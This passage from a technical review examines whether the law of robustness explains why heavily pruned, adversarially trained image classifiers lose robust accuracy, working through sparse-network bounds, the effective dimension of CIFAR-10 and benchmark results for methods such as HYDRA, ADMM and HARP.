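If a pruned network is limited by a lack of parameters, its robust accuracy should fall on the training images as well as on new ones, and weakening the attack should restore much of it. The theorems about fitting can't explain why a network would stay robust on its training images and fail only on new ones.

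None of the theorems predicts a collapse at 99% sparsity. At that level a ResNet-18 keeps about 112,000 weights, which is more than any of the necessary parameter counts in the table and fewer than any of the sufficient ones. The fixed-depth bound from Gao and colleagues comes closest to predicting a collapse. If every unknown constant is set to 1, it gives a minimum of roughly 300,000 parameters for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 reaches that size at about 97% sparsity. But the true constants could easily change this minimum by a factor of ten, and the bound assumes arbitrary labels and an attack nearly as large as the separation allows. The exponential bounds for new data cannot locate a collapse, because even the dense ResNet-18 is far below them.

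## Applying the bound to pruned networks: which parameters count

A ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity has about 112,000 nonzero weights, which a pruning method picked from 11 million. To apply the law of robustness to such a network, we have to decide which of these numbers to use for $p$. In theory, the right value is close to 112,000. That count leaves out the choice of mask, which is another way to fit the data, but the full 11 million includes weights that stay at zero regardless of training.

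### The sparse clause

The last part of the main theorem of Bubeck and Sellke covers this case. Suppose that every network in the class has at most $s$ nonzero weights out of $p$ possible ones. Then a function that fits the training data below the noise level by a margin $\varepsilon$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{C c}}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{s\,\log\!\big(p\,(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)\big)+\log(4/\delta)}}$$

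where $C$ is an absolute constant, $c$ is the isoperimetry constant, and $W$ and $J$ describe the range of the weights and how fast the output changes with them. In the version for dense networks, the first term under the fraction is $p\log(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)$. Sparsity thus replaces the factor $p$ with $s$ and moves $p$ inside the logarithm.

The change comes from counting functions. The proof of the law lays a grid over the possible weights, which needs at most $(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)^s$ points for a single mask. There are at most $p^s$ masks, because each of the $s$ surviving weights can be in at most $p$ places. Multiplying the two bounds and taking the logarithm gives $s\log p+s\log(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)$, so choosing a mask adds only $\log p$ per surviving weight. For ResNet-18 this is 16.2, and a parent network ten times as large would raise it to 18.5. These figures overstate the effect,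 because $p^s$ counts the same mask once for every order in which its weights could be listed. The exact number of masks at 99% sparsity gives 5.6 per surviving weight.

A shared weight counts once in the law. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the usual parameter count of a ResNet-18 is the right starting point.

Bubeck and Sellke point out that distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs, can't get around the law unless the large network is exponentially large. The hope is that the small network will copy a smooth fit it could not have found alone. But Bubeck and Sellke's theorem holds simultaneously for every function the small network can compute, so it applies whether labels or a teacher's outputs guided the training. If the large network also determines which connections the small one keeps, the sparse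 clause applies and the bound depends on the large network's size through the logarithm. If the small architecture was fixed in advance, the logarithm disappears.

Like the rest of the law, this conclusion applies only to networks that fit the training data below the noise level. A small network that copies its teacher's general behaviour without reproducing the mislabelled training examples does not meet this condition, so the theorem places no limit on how smooth it can be.

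### The information in the mask

The sparse clause accounts for every mask that a pruning method could have chosen. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) accounts only for how much the choice depended on the data, measured by the mutual information $I(m;\mathcal D)$ between the mask $m$ and the training data $\mathcal D$. This is the number of bits by which knowing the mask reduces our uncertainty about the data. A randomly drawn mask carries no information about the data. If we draw a million random masks and keep the one that performs best on the training data, that mask carries at most 20 bits, which is less than a single 32-bit weight can hold.

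Their effective parameter count is

$$p_{\text{eff}}=I(m;\mathcal D)+b\,s,\qquad b=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{60WJ}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $s$ is the average number of surviving weights and $b$ is the number of bits needed to specify each one finely enough. Under the same assumptions as before, a network that fits below the noise level by $\varepsilon$ has, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

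$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1152\sqrt{c}}\sqrt{\frac{nd\,\delta}{p_{\text{eff}}+\frac{\delta}{2}\log(4/\delta)}}$$

The original proof shows that no smooth function in the class correlates with the label noise by chance, so the requirement grows with the number of functions. Kumar and colleagues consider only the function that training returns. If training picked this function without using the data, its correlation with the noise would be small no matter how many alternatives there were. An information-theoretic lemma then limits how much the correlation can grow when training does use the data. The trained network's information about the data is the sum of the information in the mask and the information in the weights given the mask, and the second part is at most $b$ bits per surviving weight. The drawback of this approach is the factor $\delta$ under the square root, which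 makes the bound ten times weaker at $\delta=1\%$.

Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore have different effective parameter counts. SynFlow prunes before training without using any data, so its masks carry no information about the data. SNIP and GraSP also prune before training. They use training examples only to compute statistics of a network whose weights are still random, and Kumar and colleagues expect the resulting masks to carry little or no information. Iterative magnitude pruning trains the whole network, removes the smallest 20% of the weights, resets the others to their starting values and repeats. Reaching 99% sparsity takes 21 rounds, and in each round the training labels influence which weights end up small, so the final mask should carry information about the data. Masks that come from scores learned on adversarial examples should too, for the same reason.

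This is an argument about what pruning methods probably do, not a theorem. Mutual information is practically impossible to compute for a network of normal size, so Kumar and colleagues measured it exactly only in a toy network with 21 parameters and six training examples. With fixed starting weights, each method turns a data set into one mask, so they only had to draw 32,000 samples and count how often each mask appeared. Iterative magnitude pruning and magnitude pruning after training gave more informative masks than SNIP and GraSP. However, layer collapse had already broken these small networks at high sparsities, and they are not confident that the experiment is representative. They also ran larger experiments that measure memorisation as a stand-in for information.

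In an extreme example, nearly all of the fitting happens in the mask. A network has one huge layer of hidden units with fixed random weights, and pruning only decides which units to keep. If the layer is large enough, every training image has some unit whose weights almost coincide with it and which, with a suitable bias, responds only to that image. Keeping one such unit per image memorises all $n$ examples smoothly with only $n$ surviving units, far below $nd$. The remaining information is in the mask, since picking each matching unit takes a number of bits proportional to $d$. But random weights come within 1% of a given image with a probability of roughly $100^{-d}$, so for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image the layer would need over $10^{6000}$ units.

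Under the law, for a pruned network to fit the data smoothly with $s$ surviving weights, where $s$ is well below $nd$, its parent needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $nd/s$. For a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, $nd/s$ is about 1,370, and $e^{1370}$ has about 600 digits.

More information in the mask doesn't by itself make a network robust. For example, encoding the training images in the mask would raise the effective parameter count but leave the network useless. The theorem gives only a lower limit on steepness, and an actual network can be much steeper.

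### How much a mask can add

Kumar and colleagues compare pruning methods by their rate of growth and don't put numbers on a real network, but the ceiling is easy to calculate. A mask can't carry more bits than it takes to say which of the possible masks it is. For ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, that is

$$\log_2\binom{11{,}173{,}962}{111{,}740}\ \approx\ 11.17\text{ million}\times\Big(0.01\log_2 100+0.99\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.99}\Big)\ \approx\ 0.90\text{ million bits}$$

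or about 8 bits per surviving weight. If each surviving weight counts for $b$ bits, the mask can therefore raise the effective parameter count by a factor of at most about $1+8/b$. The same calculation at other sparsities gives the following limits.

| Sparsity | Surviving weights | Most bits in the mask | Bits per surviving weight | Largest increase, 32-bit weights | Largest increase, 8-bit weights |
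|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.12 million | 5.24 million | 4.7 | 15% | 59% |
| 95% | 0.56 million | 3.20 million | 5.7 | 18% | 72% |
| 99% | 0.11 million | 0.90 million | 8.1 | 25% | 101% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 million | 0.13 million | 11.4 | 36% | 143% |

With 32-bit weights, the best possible mask at 99% sparsity has the same effect on the bound as keeping 1.25% of the weights instead of 1%. Because the bound depends on the square root of the count, this lowers the required steepness by only about a tenth. As Kumar and colleagues stress, the relative advantage of an informative mask grows without limit as sparsity approaches 100%, but this growth is only logarithmic, and the total number of bits in the mask shrinks along with the network.

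The right value of $b$ is uncertain. A 32-bit weight may hold fewer than 32 bits of information about the training data, and if training effectively set only two bits of each weight, the mask could raise the count fivefold. In the theorem, however, $b$ can be much larger than 32. Bubeck and Sellke's general estimate of $J$ for deep networks grows so quickly with the number of layers that $b$ is several hundred bits for 18 layers, and the mask then adds at most a few per cent to the count.

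### Where the threshold falls on CIFAR-10

None of these papers applies the law to a pruned CIFAR-10 network, so the figures in this subsection are calculated directly from the formulas. The calculation sets all constants and logarithms to 1, counts only surviving weights, and at first ignores the factor for the noise level. For images rescaled to a typical length of 1, the law then requires a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{nd/s}$, which equals 1 when $s=nd$.

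With 50,000 training images of 3,072 colour values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. A dense ResNet-18 has about one-fourteenth as many parameters, so on this reading it is already below the threshold before any pruning. Yet dense ResNet-18s still classify roughly half of their test images correctly under attack.

The result is very different if $d$ is the effective dimension. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension for several image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. The higher the dimension, the faster a ball's volume grows with its radius. In 26 dimensions, a ball that holds 20 neighbours is only 12% wider than one that holds a single neighbour, while in two dimensions it is about four and a half times as wide. For each image, they divided the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour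 by the distance to each nearer one and took the logarithm of each ratio. The estimated dimension at that image is 1 divided by the average of these logarithms.

Pope and colleagues then combined these values over the data set. To check the method, they applied it to artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimate settled near ten. For CIFAR-10, their estimates were 13 with three neighbours, 21 with five, 25 with ten and 26 with twenty.

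| Sparsity | $\sqrt{nd/s}$ with $d$ = 3,072 | $\sqrt{nd/s}$ with $d$ = 26 | $\sqrt{nd/s}$ with $d$ = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 11.7 | 1.08 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 16.6 | 1.53 | 1.08 |
| 99% | 37.1 | 3.41 | 2.41 |

With 26 dimensions, $nd$ is 1.3 million and the network falls below the threshold at 88% sparsity. With 13 dimensions, it does so at 94%. A network with 99% of its weights removed would be six to twelve times too small. This version of the calculation best fits the idea that very sparse networks lose robustness because they have too few parameters.

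The variance of CIFAR-10 images also makes a dimension of a few dozen plausible. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports that the 16 directions in which these images vary most contain about 72% of the total variance. The largest therefore contains at least 4.5%, about the share of each direction in a Gaussian with 22 equal directions. On a Gaussian with the variances of CIFAR-10, smooth functions would spread out at least as much as on this 22-dimensional one, and isoperimetry limits this spread. But real images may not behave like a single Gaussian. The theorem allows mixtures, and some of the variance may separate clusters of images instead of spreading each cluster out.

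Pope and colleagues also found that networks needed more training examples to learn images with a higher intrinsic dimension, while adding pixels by resizing the images made little difference. This result supports using an effective dimension for questions about learning, but they measured ordinary accuracy, not robustness. A function can also be smooth along the surface where realistic images lie but steep in directions that leave it, and a law that uses only the surface's dimension would not account for that steepness.

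The threshold near 90% also depends on the noise level. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, as in the estimate Wu, Huang and Zhang cite, the noise level for two classes is 0.13. A perfect fit would then need only $0.13nd$ parameters, and the threshold would rise to between 98.5% and 99.3% sparsity.

The number of parameters required also depends on how smooth the function must be. A Lipschitz constant of 1 requires $nd$ parameters, but robustness against the usual attack requires fewer. That attack can change every colour value by 8/255, which moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 after we subtract the average colour, so the attack can move it by about an eighth of its length. With images scaled to length 1, a function that equals 1 or −1 on the training images therefore keeps its sign under attack if its Lipschitz constant is below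 8. This reduces the number of parameters required by a factor of $8^2 = 64$, to 2.4 million with 3,072 dimensions and to about 20,000 with 26. A ResNet-18 reaches these sizes at 79% and 99.8% sparsity.

Different reasonable choices therefore put the threshold anywhere from more parameters than the dense network has to fewer than remain at 99% sparsity. A collapse at almost any sparsity would match one of these thresholds, so the match near 90% is weak evidence.

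### With explicit constants there is no cliff

Peter's constants make the bound much weaker still. His theorem does not treat sparse networks separately, but it applies to a network with a fixed mask because that is a model with $s$ parameters. If the labels are coin flips, $d$ is 3,072 and every other quantity takes its most favourable value, the theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.004 for the dense ResNet-18, 0.012 at 90% sparsity and 0.037 at 99%. Allowing the mask to depend on the data lowers the bounds for the sparse networks.

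Two random images of length 1 in high dimensions are about 1.4 apart, so any function that fits labels of 1 and −1 on them must have a slope of at least 1.4 somewhere. Both bounds are lower than this. With an effective dimension of 26 and a failure probability of 1%, Peter's bound can't exceed 1 at any network size. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues has a larger constant and the extra factor $\delta$, and at 99% sparsity it guarantees a slope of only about 0.001.

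Peter notes that Bubeck and Sellke's proof contains the same leading constant of 1/512. Better proofs may give a much larger constant. But at 99% sparsity, they would have to improve the bound by a factor of nearly 40 before it implied anything that doesn't already follow from having two differently labelled images.

The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, so removing nine tenths of the remaining weights always multiplies it by 3.2, whether the network goes from dense to 90% sparsity or from 99% to 99.9%. The bound therefore has no threshold. Robust accuracy could still drop abruptly if many images had similar margins, because a gradual loss of smoothness would then make them all vulnerable to attack at about the same sparsity. This drop would come from the distribution of margins, which the law does not describe.

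### Do sparse robust networks fit below the noise level?

Everything so far assumes that the pruned network fits its training data below the noise level. Kumar and colleagues call this a weak assumption that usually holds. They point out that image classifiers with nearly perfect test accuracy often have a lower loss on training images than on test images, and conclude that such networks have memorised some noise. They also cite an argument that memorising rare examples may be necessary for the best accuracy. But their examples are dense networks trained in the ordinary way.

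Adversarial training can also overfit dense networks. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked a network on CIFAR-10 throughout training. Its error on attacked test images fell to a minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Changing the size of the network did not prevent this. The best network came from the middle of training, before most of the overfitting, so the most robust networks may be those that come closest to avoiding the law's condition.

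A gap between training and test error doesn't prove that a network has met this condition. A network that misclassifies 20% of its training images and 25% of its test images has learned some peculiarities of the training set, but if only 3% of the labels are wrong, its training error is still far above the noise level.

Sparse networks are more likely to be in this position. Mądry and colleagues found that smaller networks have a higher loss on adversarial training examples. Studies of pruning usually report test accuracy rather than training error, but a dense network of similar size gives a rough idea of the training error. The narrowest wide ResNet in the width experiments had a little under half a million parameters and classified 76% of clean test images correctly. If it did only slightly better on its training images, it got about a fifth of them wrong. In a two-class problem with labels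 of 1 and −1, each mistake has a squared error of at least 1, so this error rate would give a training error of at least 0.2, above the noise level of 0.13. A ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity has only a quarter as many weights as this wide ResNet.

If sparse networks do underfit in this way, the law sets no lower limit on their Lipschitz constant. It could still explain why a small network fails to memorise mislabelled images when adversarial training keeps it smooth. But that failure wouldn't reduce accuracy on new images, because memorised noise doesn't help to classify them. If test accuracy falls, the network has also lost part of the real pattern, and the law doesn't specify how many parameters are needed to learn that pattern.

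Dense networks can both satisfy the condition and be smooth, but only with unusual training. Prach and Lampert used networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A convolutional network and a fully connected one both fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect guaranteed accuracy on training images even for perturbations of Euclidean length 1, about seven times the usual limit for such guarantees. Both networks did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not what currently limits robust accuracy, though they expect larger networks to help once there is far more training data.

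Their Lipschitz constant of 1 is for images at the original scale. It corresponds to a constant of about 14 for images rescaled to length 1. At 14, the simplified law requires about 0.8 million parameters, compared with 154 million at 1, so the result doesn't contradict the law.

Fitting the training set this well took 3,000 passes through it, without the random crops, flips and blanked-out patches that normally vary the images. These variations make memorisation much harder. When Prach and Lampert kept only the 16 directions of greatest variance, guaranteed accuracy on the training images was 97% without the variations and 64% with them. A pruned network trained for a normal length of time on varied images may never come close to fitting below the noise level, even if it has enough parameters.

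At 99% sparsity, a network's size alone doesn't rule out fitting the data below the noise level. Peter proves that fitting below the noise level by $\varepsilon$ requires at least about $n\varepsilon^2$ parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, however steep the function is. On CIFAR-10 this is at most 50,000, and a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity has more than twice that many weights. With Peter's explicit constants, the proof rules out only models with about ten parameters or fewer.

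The condition is easier to meet if we read the noise level more broadly. Bubeck and Sellke, as well as Kumar and colleagues, suggest that it could stand for the part of the task that is too hard for a given kind of model to learn. A sparse network can represent less of the true pattern, so its noise level in this sense would be higher and its training error could more easily fall below it. However, the proofs rely on noise that nobody could predict from the input, and a complicated pattern is not noise of that kind. Bubeck and Sellke believe that some version of the law holds without noise, but they expect that proving it would require analyzing how training works as well as what a network can represent.

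Kumar and colleagues accept that the condition fails for large language models, which train on each example only once and so can't memorise its noise through repetition. They suspect that similar limits on pruning exist for these models but say that proving them will take a different theory.

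## Pruning adversarially trained networks: how fast robustness falls

Pruning 90% of an adversarially trained network's weights usually lowers its robust accuracy by only a few points. Pruning 99% lowers it by 3 to 30 points, depending on the network and the pruning method. The same measurements can support or contradict researchers' frequent claim that robustness fails before clean accuracy does, depending on how one compares the drops in robust and clean accuracy.

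### ADMM and HYDRA

*Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* shrinks most of an adversarially trained network's weights before removing any. Its method, ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers), keeps two copies of the weights, one unrestricted and one limited to a fixed number of nonzero weights. Training reduces the first copy's loss on adversarial examples and penalises it for differing from the second. ADMM then rebuilds the second copy from the largest weights of the first and repeats both steps. By the end the copies almost agree, so removing the small weights changes little, and adversarial fine-tuning repairs some of the damage.

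ADMM still assumes that small weights are the least useful ones. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, dropped this assumption and let the loss on adversarial examples decide which weights to keep. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the dense network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score proportional to the weight itself, scaled separately in each layer.
3. Freeze the weights and train the scores for 20 passes through the data. The network uses only the weights with the largest scores, but each update changes all the scores, so a weight can drop out and come back.
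4. Keep the weights with the largest scores, with the same sparsity in every layer, and remove the rest.
5. Fine-tune the surviving weights adversarially for 100 passes.

The second step was important. At 99% sparsity, a VGG16 (an older 16-layer image network without shortcut connections) reached 41.7% robust accuracy when the scores started from the weights, but less than 37% when they started from random values.

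The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. For the first four rows, Sehwag and colleagues used a newer form of adversarial training and 500,000 extra images. For the last two, they pruned a network trained with the original method of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and pruning method | Dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, magnitude | 82.7 / 51.9 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
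| VGG16, HYDRA | same network | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| WRN-28-4, magnitude | 85.6 / 57.2 | 82.8 / 53.8 | 79.3 / 48.8 | 66.6 / 36.1 |
| WRN-28-4, HYDRA | same network | 83.7 / 55.2 | 82.7 / 54.2 | 75.6 / 47.3 |
| VGG16, original training, ADMM | 79.4 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 44.4 | 72.9 / 43.6 | 55.2 / 34.1 |
| VGG16, original training, HYDRA | same network | 76.6 / 45.1 | 74.0 / 44.7 | 59.9 / 37.9 |

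With the newer training, HYDRA's VGG16 at 99% sparsity kept 89% of its clean accuracy and 80% of its robust accuracy. With the original training, ADMM's network kept more of its robust accuracy (77%) than of its clean accuracy (70%), and up to 95% sparsity its robust accuracy barely changed while its clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points. The VGG16s all have the same number of weights at a given sparsity, so parameter count alone can't determine which accuracy falls first.

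In an appendix, Sehwag and colleagues conclude that, as sparsity rises, adversarially trained networks lose robust accuracy faster than normally trained networks lose clean accuracy. They trained VGG4, a small network with 460,000 parameters, from scratch at several sparsities. At 75% sparsity, the adversarially trained network kept 74% of the dense network's robust accuracy, while a normally trained one kept 92% of its clean accuracy. When they lowered the attack limit from 8/255 to 2/255, the adversarially trained network kept 79%. Larger networks lost robustness more slowly, but still faster than normally trained ones lost clean accuracy. At 75% sparsity VGG4 has about 115,000 weights left, about as many as a ResNet-18 at 99%, so a given sparsity is much harsher for a small network.

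Heavy pruning lowers both the clean and the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network. Pruning to 99% sparsity with HYDRA lowered a normally trained VGG16's clean accuracy by 4.7 points, but it lowered an adversarially trained VGG16's clean accuracy by 9.5 points and its robust accuracy by 10.2. WRN-28-4 lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy with normal training, and about 10 points of both clean and robust accuracy with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore seems to make it harder for a sparse network to classify any image, attacked or not.

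Two further results from Sehwag and colleagues bear on the effective parameter count. They stored the weights of a 99% sparse VGG16 in 6 bits each, and its clean accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 73.1% at 12 bits. Robust accuracy also held up, but they had to measure it with weaker attacks because PGD doesn't work on such networks. At this sparsity, the mask that records which weights survive can carry about 8 bits per surviving weight, so it could hold more information than the 6-bit weights. They also took a normally trained VGG16 with 0% robust accuracy and removed half its weights according to scores learned on adversarial examples. Robust accuracy rose to 43.5% without any change to the remaining weights. Choosing which weights to keep can evidently provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does, at least when half the weights remain.

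### Weak attacks flattened the curves

Most early results relied on PGD, and tests with AutoAttack have since lowered them. *Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023) retested ADMM, HYDRA and ATMC on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. ATMC combines pruning with low-precision weights. The table compares the robust accuracies from the original papers or their software with those from the new tests.

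| Method and network | Earlier figure, 90% → 95% sparsity | AutoAttack, 90% → 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.78 → 43.24 | 38.20 → 36.30 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.83 → 42.75 | 36.90 → 35.70 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 43.37 → 44.17 | 44.07 → 43.00 |
| ADMM, VGG16 | 43.56 → 43.96 | 40.50 → 38.20 |
| HYDRA, WRN-28-4 | 55.20 → 54.20 | 52.80 → 50.90 |
| HYDRA, VGG16 | 49.50 → 48.70 | 46.70 → 45.10 |

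The weaker attacks also hid part of the effect of sparsity. Under them, three of the six networks appeared to become more robust when pruned from 90% to 95%, but under AutoAttack all six became less robust. Each figure is based on 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so no single fall is convincing, but all six would be unlikely to fall by chance.

In their later survey of 26 methods, Piras and colleagues found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, and that three had been tested only with PGD using fewer than ten steps. They retrained networks with several of the methods and compared the AutoAttack results with the PGD figures in the original papers, which were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. One of the largest differences was for TwinRep, whose ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity scored 49.30% in the original paper and 42.93% in the new test. Some of these gaps may arise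 because the retrained networks aren't the ones the papers tested, and their sparsities don't always match.

Dense networks also have lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests on VGG16, the dense network fell from 51.9% to 48.3% and the 95% sparse one from 48.7% to 44.8%. Comparing a dense network's PGD score with a sparse network's AutoAttack score can therefore overstate the robust accuracy lost to pruning by three or four points.

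### Dense and sparse networks under the same attack

The benchmark of Piras and colleagues avoids this problem by testing both dense and sparse networks with AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. It includes ADMM, HYDRA and HARP. HARP, from *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024), extends HYDRA by learning how many weights each layer should keep. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to copy a robust dense one, without using adversarial examples. MAD estimates how much each weight contributes to robustness and removes those that contribute least.

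The table compares each dense network with its 99% sparse version. In every cell, the first number is for clean accuracy and the second is for robust accuracy. The last column counts only accuracy above 10%, because a network can get 10% by giving the same answer for every image.

| Network and method | Dense (%) | 99% sparse (%) | Change in points | Share kept | Share kept above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
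| ResNet-18, HARP | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.1 / 45.5 | +1.8 / −4.0 | 102% / 92% | 103% / 90% |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 79.3 / 46.9 | 72.2 / 38.8 | −7.1 / −8.1 | 91% / 83% | 90% / 78% |
| ResNet-18, ADMM | 79.1 / 44.4 | 71.2 / 37.2 | −7.9 / −7.2 | 90% / 84% | 89% / 79% |
| ResNet-18, PwoA | 81.3 / 49.5 | 76.3 / 29.0 | −5.0 / −20.5 | 94% / 59% | 93% / 48% |
| ResNet-18, MAD | 80.3 / 43.5 | 58.9 / 29.3 | −21.4 / −14.2 | 73% / 67% | 70% / 57% |
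| VGG16, HARP | 80.2 / 45.1 | 79.4 / 42.0 | −0.8 / −3.1 | 99% / 93% | 99% / 91% |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 78.1 / 42.8 | 70.6 / 35.6 | −7.5 / −7.2 | 90% / 83% | 89% / 78% |
| VGG16, ADMM | 74.7 / 41.6 | 57.7 / 31.3 | −17.0 / −10.3 | 77% / 75% | 74% / 67% |
| VGG16, PwoA | 80.2 / 45.1 | 58.4 / 15.4 | −21.8 / −29.7 | 73% / 34% | 69% / 15% |
| VGG16, MAD | 76.1 / 40.3 | 43.4 / 25.9 | −32.7 / −14.4 | 57% / 64% | 50% / 52% |

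Robust accuracy fell by more percentage points than clean accuracy in five of the ten cases and by fewer in the other five. As a share of the dense network's accuracy, it fell more in nine of the ten, with MAD on VGG16 the only exception. Subtracting the 10% changes neither the count nor the exception.

The share of accuracy kept is probably the better measure of whether pruning damages robustness specifically. An image that the network already misclassifies also counts as an error under attack, so a loss of clean accuracy tends to lower robust accuracy too. Robust accuracy keeps a smaller share than clean accuracy exactly when a smaller proportion of the correctly classified images withstand the attack. For HYDRA's ResNet-18, that proportion fell from 59% before pruning to 54% afterwards. For MAD's VGG16 it rose from 53% to 60%, even though the network became much worse overall. The MAD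 results may not be typical of the method, because Piras and colleagues fell around five points short of its published accuracy when they tried to reproduce it.

PwoA is the clearest case of robustness failing before clean accuracy. Its ResNet-18 lost four times as many points of robust accuracy as clean accuracy. PwoA is also the only one of the five methods that fine-tunes without adversarial examples, so the larger loss of robustness may be due more to the fine-tuning than to the number of weights.

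The benchmark has no dense network to compare with FlyingBird, which changes its mask during training. The robust accuracy of FlyingBird's ResNet-18 was 46.5% at 90% sparsity, 46.1% at 95% and 42.0% at 99%. Its clean accuracy at the same sparsities was 80.7%, 77.4% and 75.4%. FlyingBird and HARP are the only methods with more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, and both allow some layers to be sparser than others.

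All ten methods that remove individual weights can be compared if only the sparse networks are considered. Between 90% and 99% sparsity, eight of the ten ResNet-18s lost more percentage points of clean accuracy than of robust accuracy. Proportionally, however, robust accuracy fell more than clean accuracy in eight of the ten.

HARP's ResNet-18 lost four points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, and the loss was no larger at 99%. If having too few parameters had caused the loss, it should have grown as the number of weights fell from 1.1 million to 112,000. Something in the pruning or fine-tuning is a more likely cause.

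### Filters and other data sets

Removing whole filters does more damage than removing the same percentage of single weights. With ADMM, a ResNet-18 that had lost 90% of its filters reached 70.5% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy, almost the same as one that had lost 99% of its single weights. PwoA's results for these two cases are just as close. One reason may be that when a filter is removed, the next layer's weights for that channel no longer receive any input. In a network without shortcuts, removing 90% of the filters disables about 99% of the weights. TwinRep lost much less, and its ResNet-18 kept 44.3% robust accuracy after 90% of its filters were removed.

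The results for SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, are more erratic. At 99% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 7.7 points of robust accuracy, while its VGG16 lost almost nothing. FlyingBird's ResNet-18 was more robust at 95% sparsity than at 90%. Piras and colleagues had trouble training several of the methods on SVHN and base their main conclusions on CIFAR-10.

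On ImageNet, robustness falls at lower sparsity. Sehwag and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters and tested it against PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 60.2% before pruning to 47.1% at 95% sparsity and 31.5% at 99%, while robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 21.4% and 13.0%. In the benchmark, HARP's robust accuracy fell from 22.9% at 95% sparsity to 12.6% at 99%. A 99% sparse ResNet-50 keeps more than twice as many weights as a ResNet-18 at the same sparsity, but it has to distinguish a thousand classes instead of ten. Its earlier loss of robustness fits the idea that a harder task needs more parameters. But clean accuracy also fell by almost half, so the shortage of parameters doesn't seem to affect only robustness.

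### Results from 2025 and 2026

In newer experiments with the pruning methods HARP and HYDRA, robust accuracy fell before clean accuracy by any measure. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tested them with AutoAttack. The table gives the networks' clean and robust accuracy.

| Sparsity | HARP | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.3 / 48.9 | 80.7 / 47.6 |
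| 90% | 81.6 / 49.5 | 80.9 / 46.8 |
| 95% | 82.9 / 48.3 | 80.8 / 43.0 |
| 99% | 80.7 / 42.2 | 80.5 / 36.1 |

HYDRA lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 10.7 points of robust accuracy as sparsity rose from 90% to 99%. In the earlier benchmark, the same method on the same architecture lost 4.5 points of each. Both experiments kept the same number of weights, so differences in training probably explain the discrepancy. A sparse network may have to lose some accuracy, and the training objective influences whether it loses clean or robust accuracy.

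S2AP is added to HARP and HYDRA to make the mask less sensitive to small changes in the scores. Before each update, it shifts the scores in the direction that raises the loss most, so that the update favors scores that still work well after such a shift. At 99% sparsity, it raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points for HARP and 1.1 for HYDRA. The gain for HYDRA is smaller than the variation between runs, and most of the decline in robust accuracy remains.

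Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, pruned ordinary networks and converted them into spiking ones, whose units communicate by on-off pulses. The dense spiking network had 92.0% clean and 27.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the network at 70% sparsity was no less robust. At 99% sparsity, with HARP's pruning method, clean accuracy was 85.2% and robust accuracy was 22.9%. Clean accuracy fell by more percentage points (6.8 versus 5.0), but robust accuracy fell more in proportion, to 82% of its dense value compared with 93% for clean accuracy.

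Some recent comparisons stop at sparsities too low to show what happens in very sparse networks. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), for instance, gives results at 90% and 95% sparsity. It reports robust accuracy up to 8.7 points higher than ADMM's under AutoAttack. On WRN-28-10, its best robust accuracy against PGD fell only from 54.91% at 90% sparsity to 53.67% at 95%.

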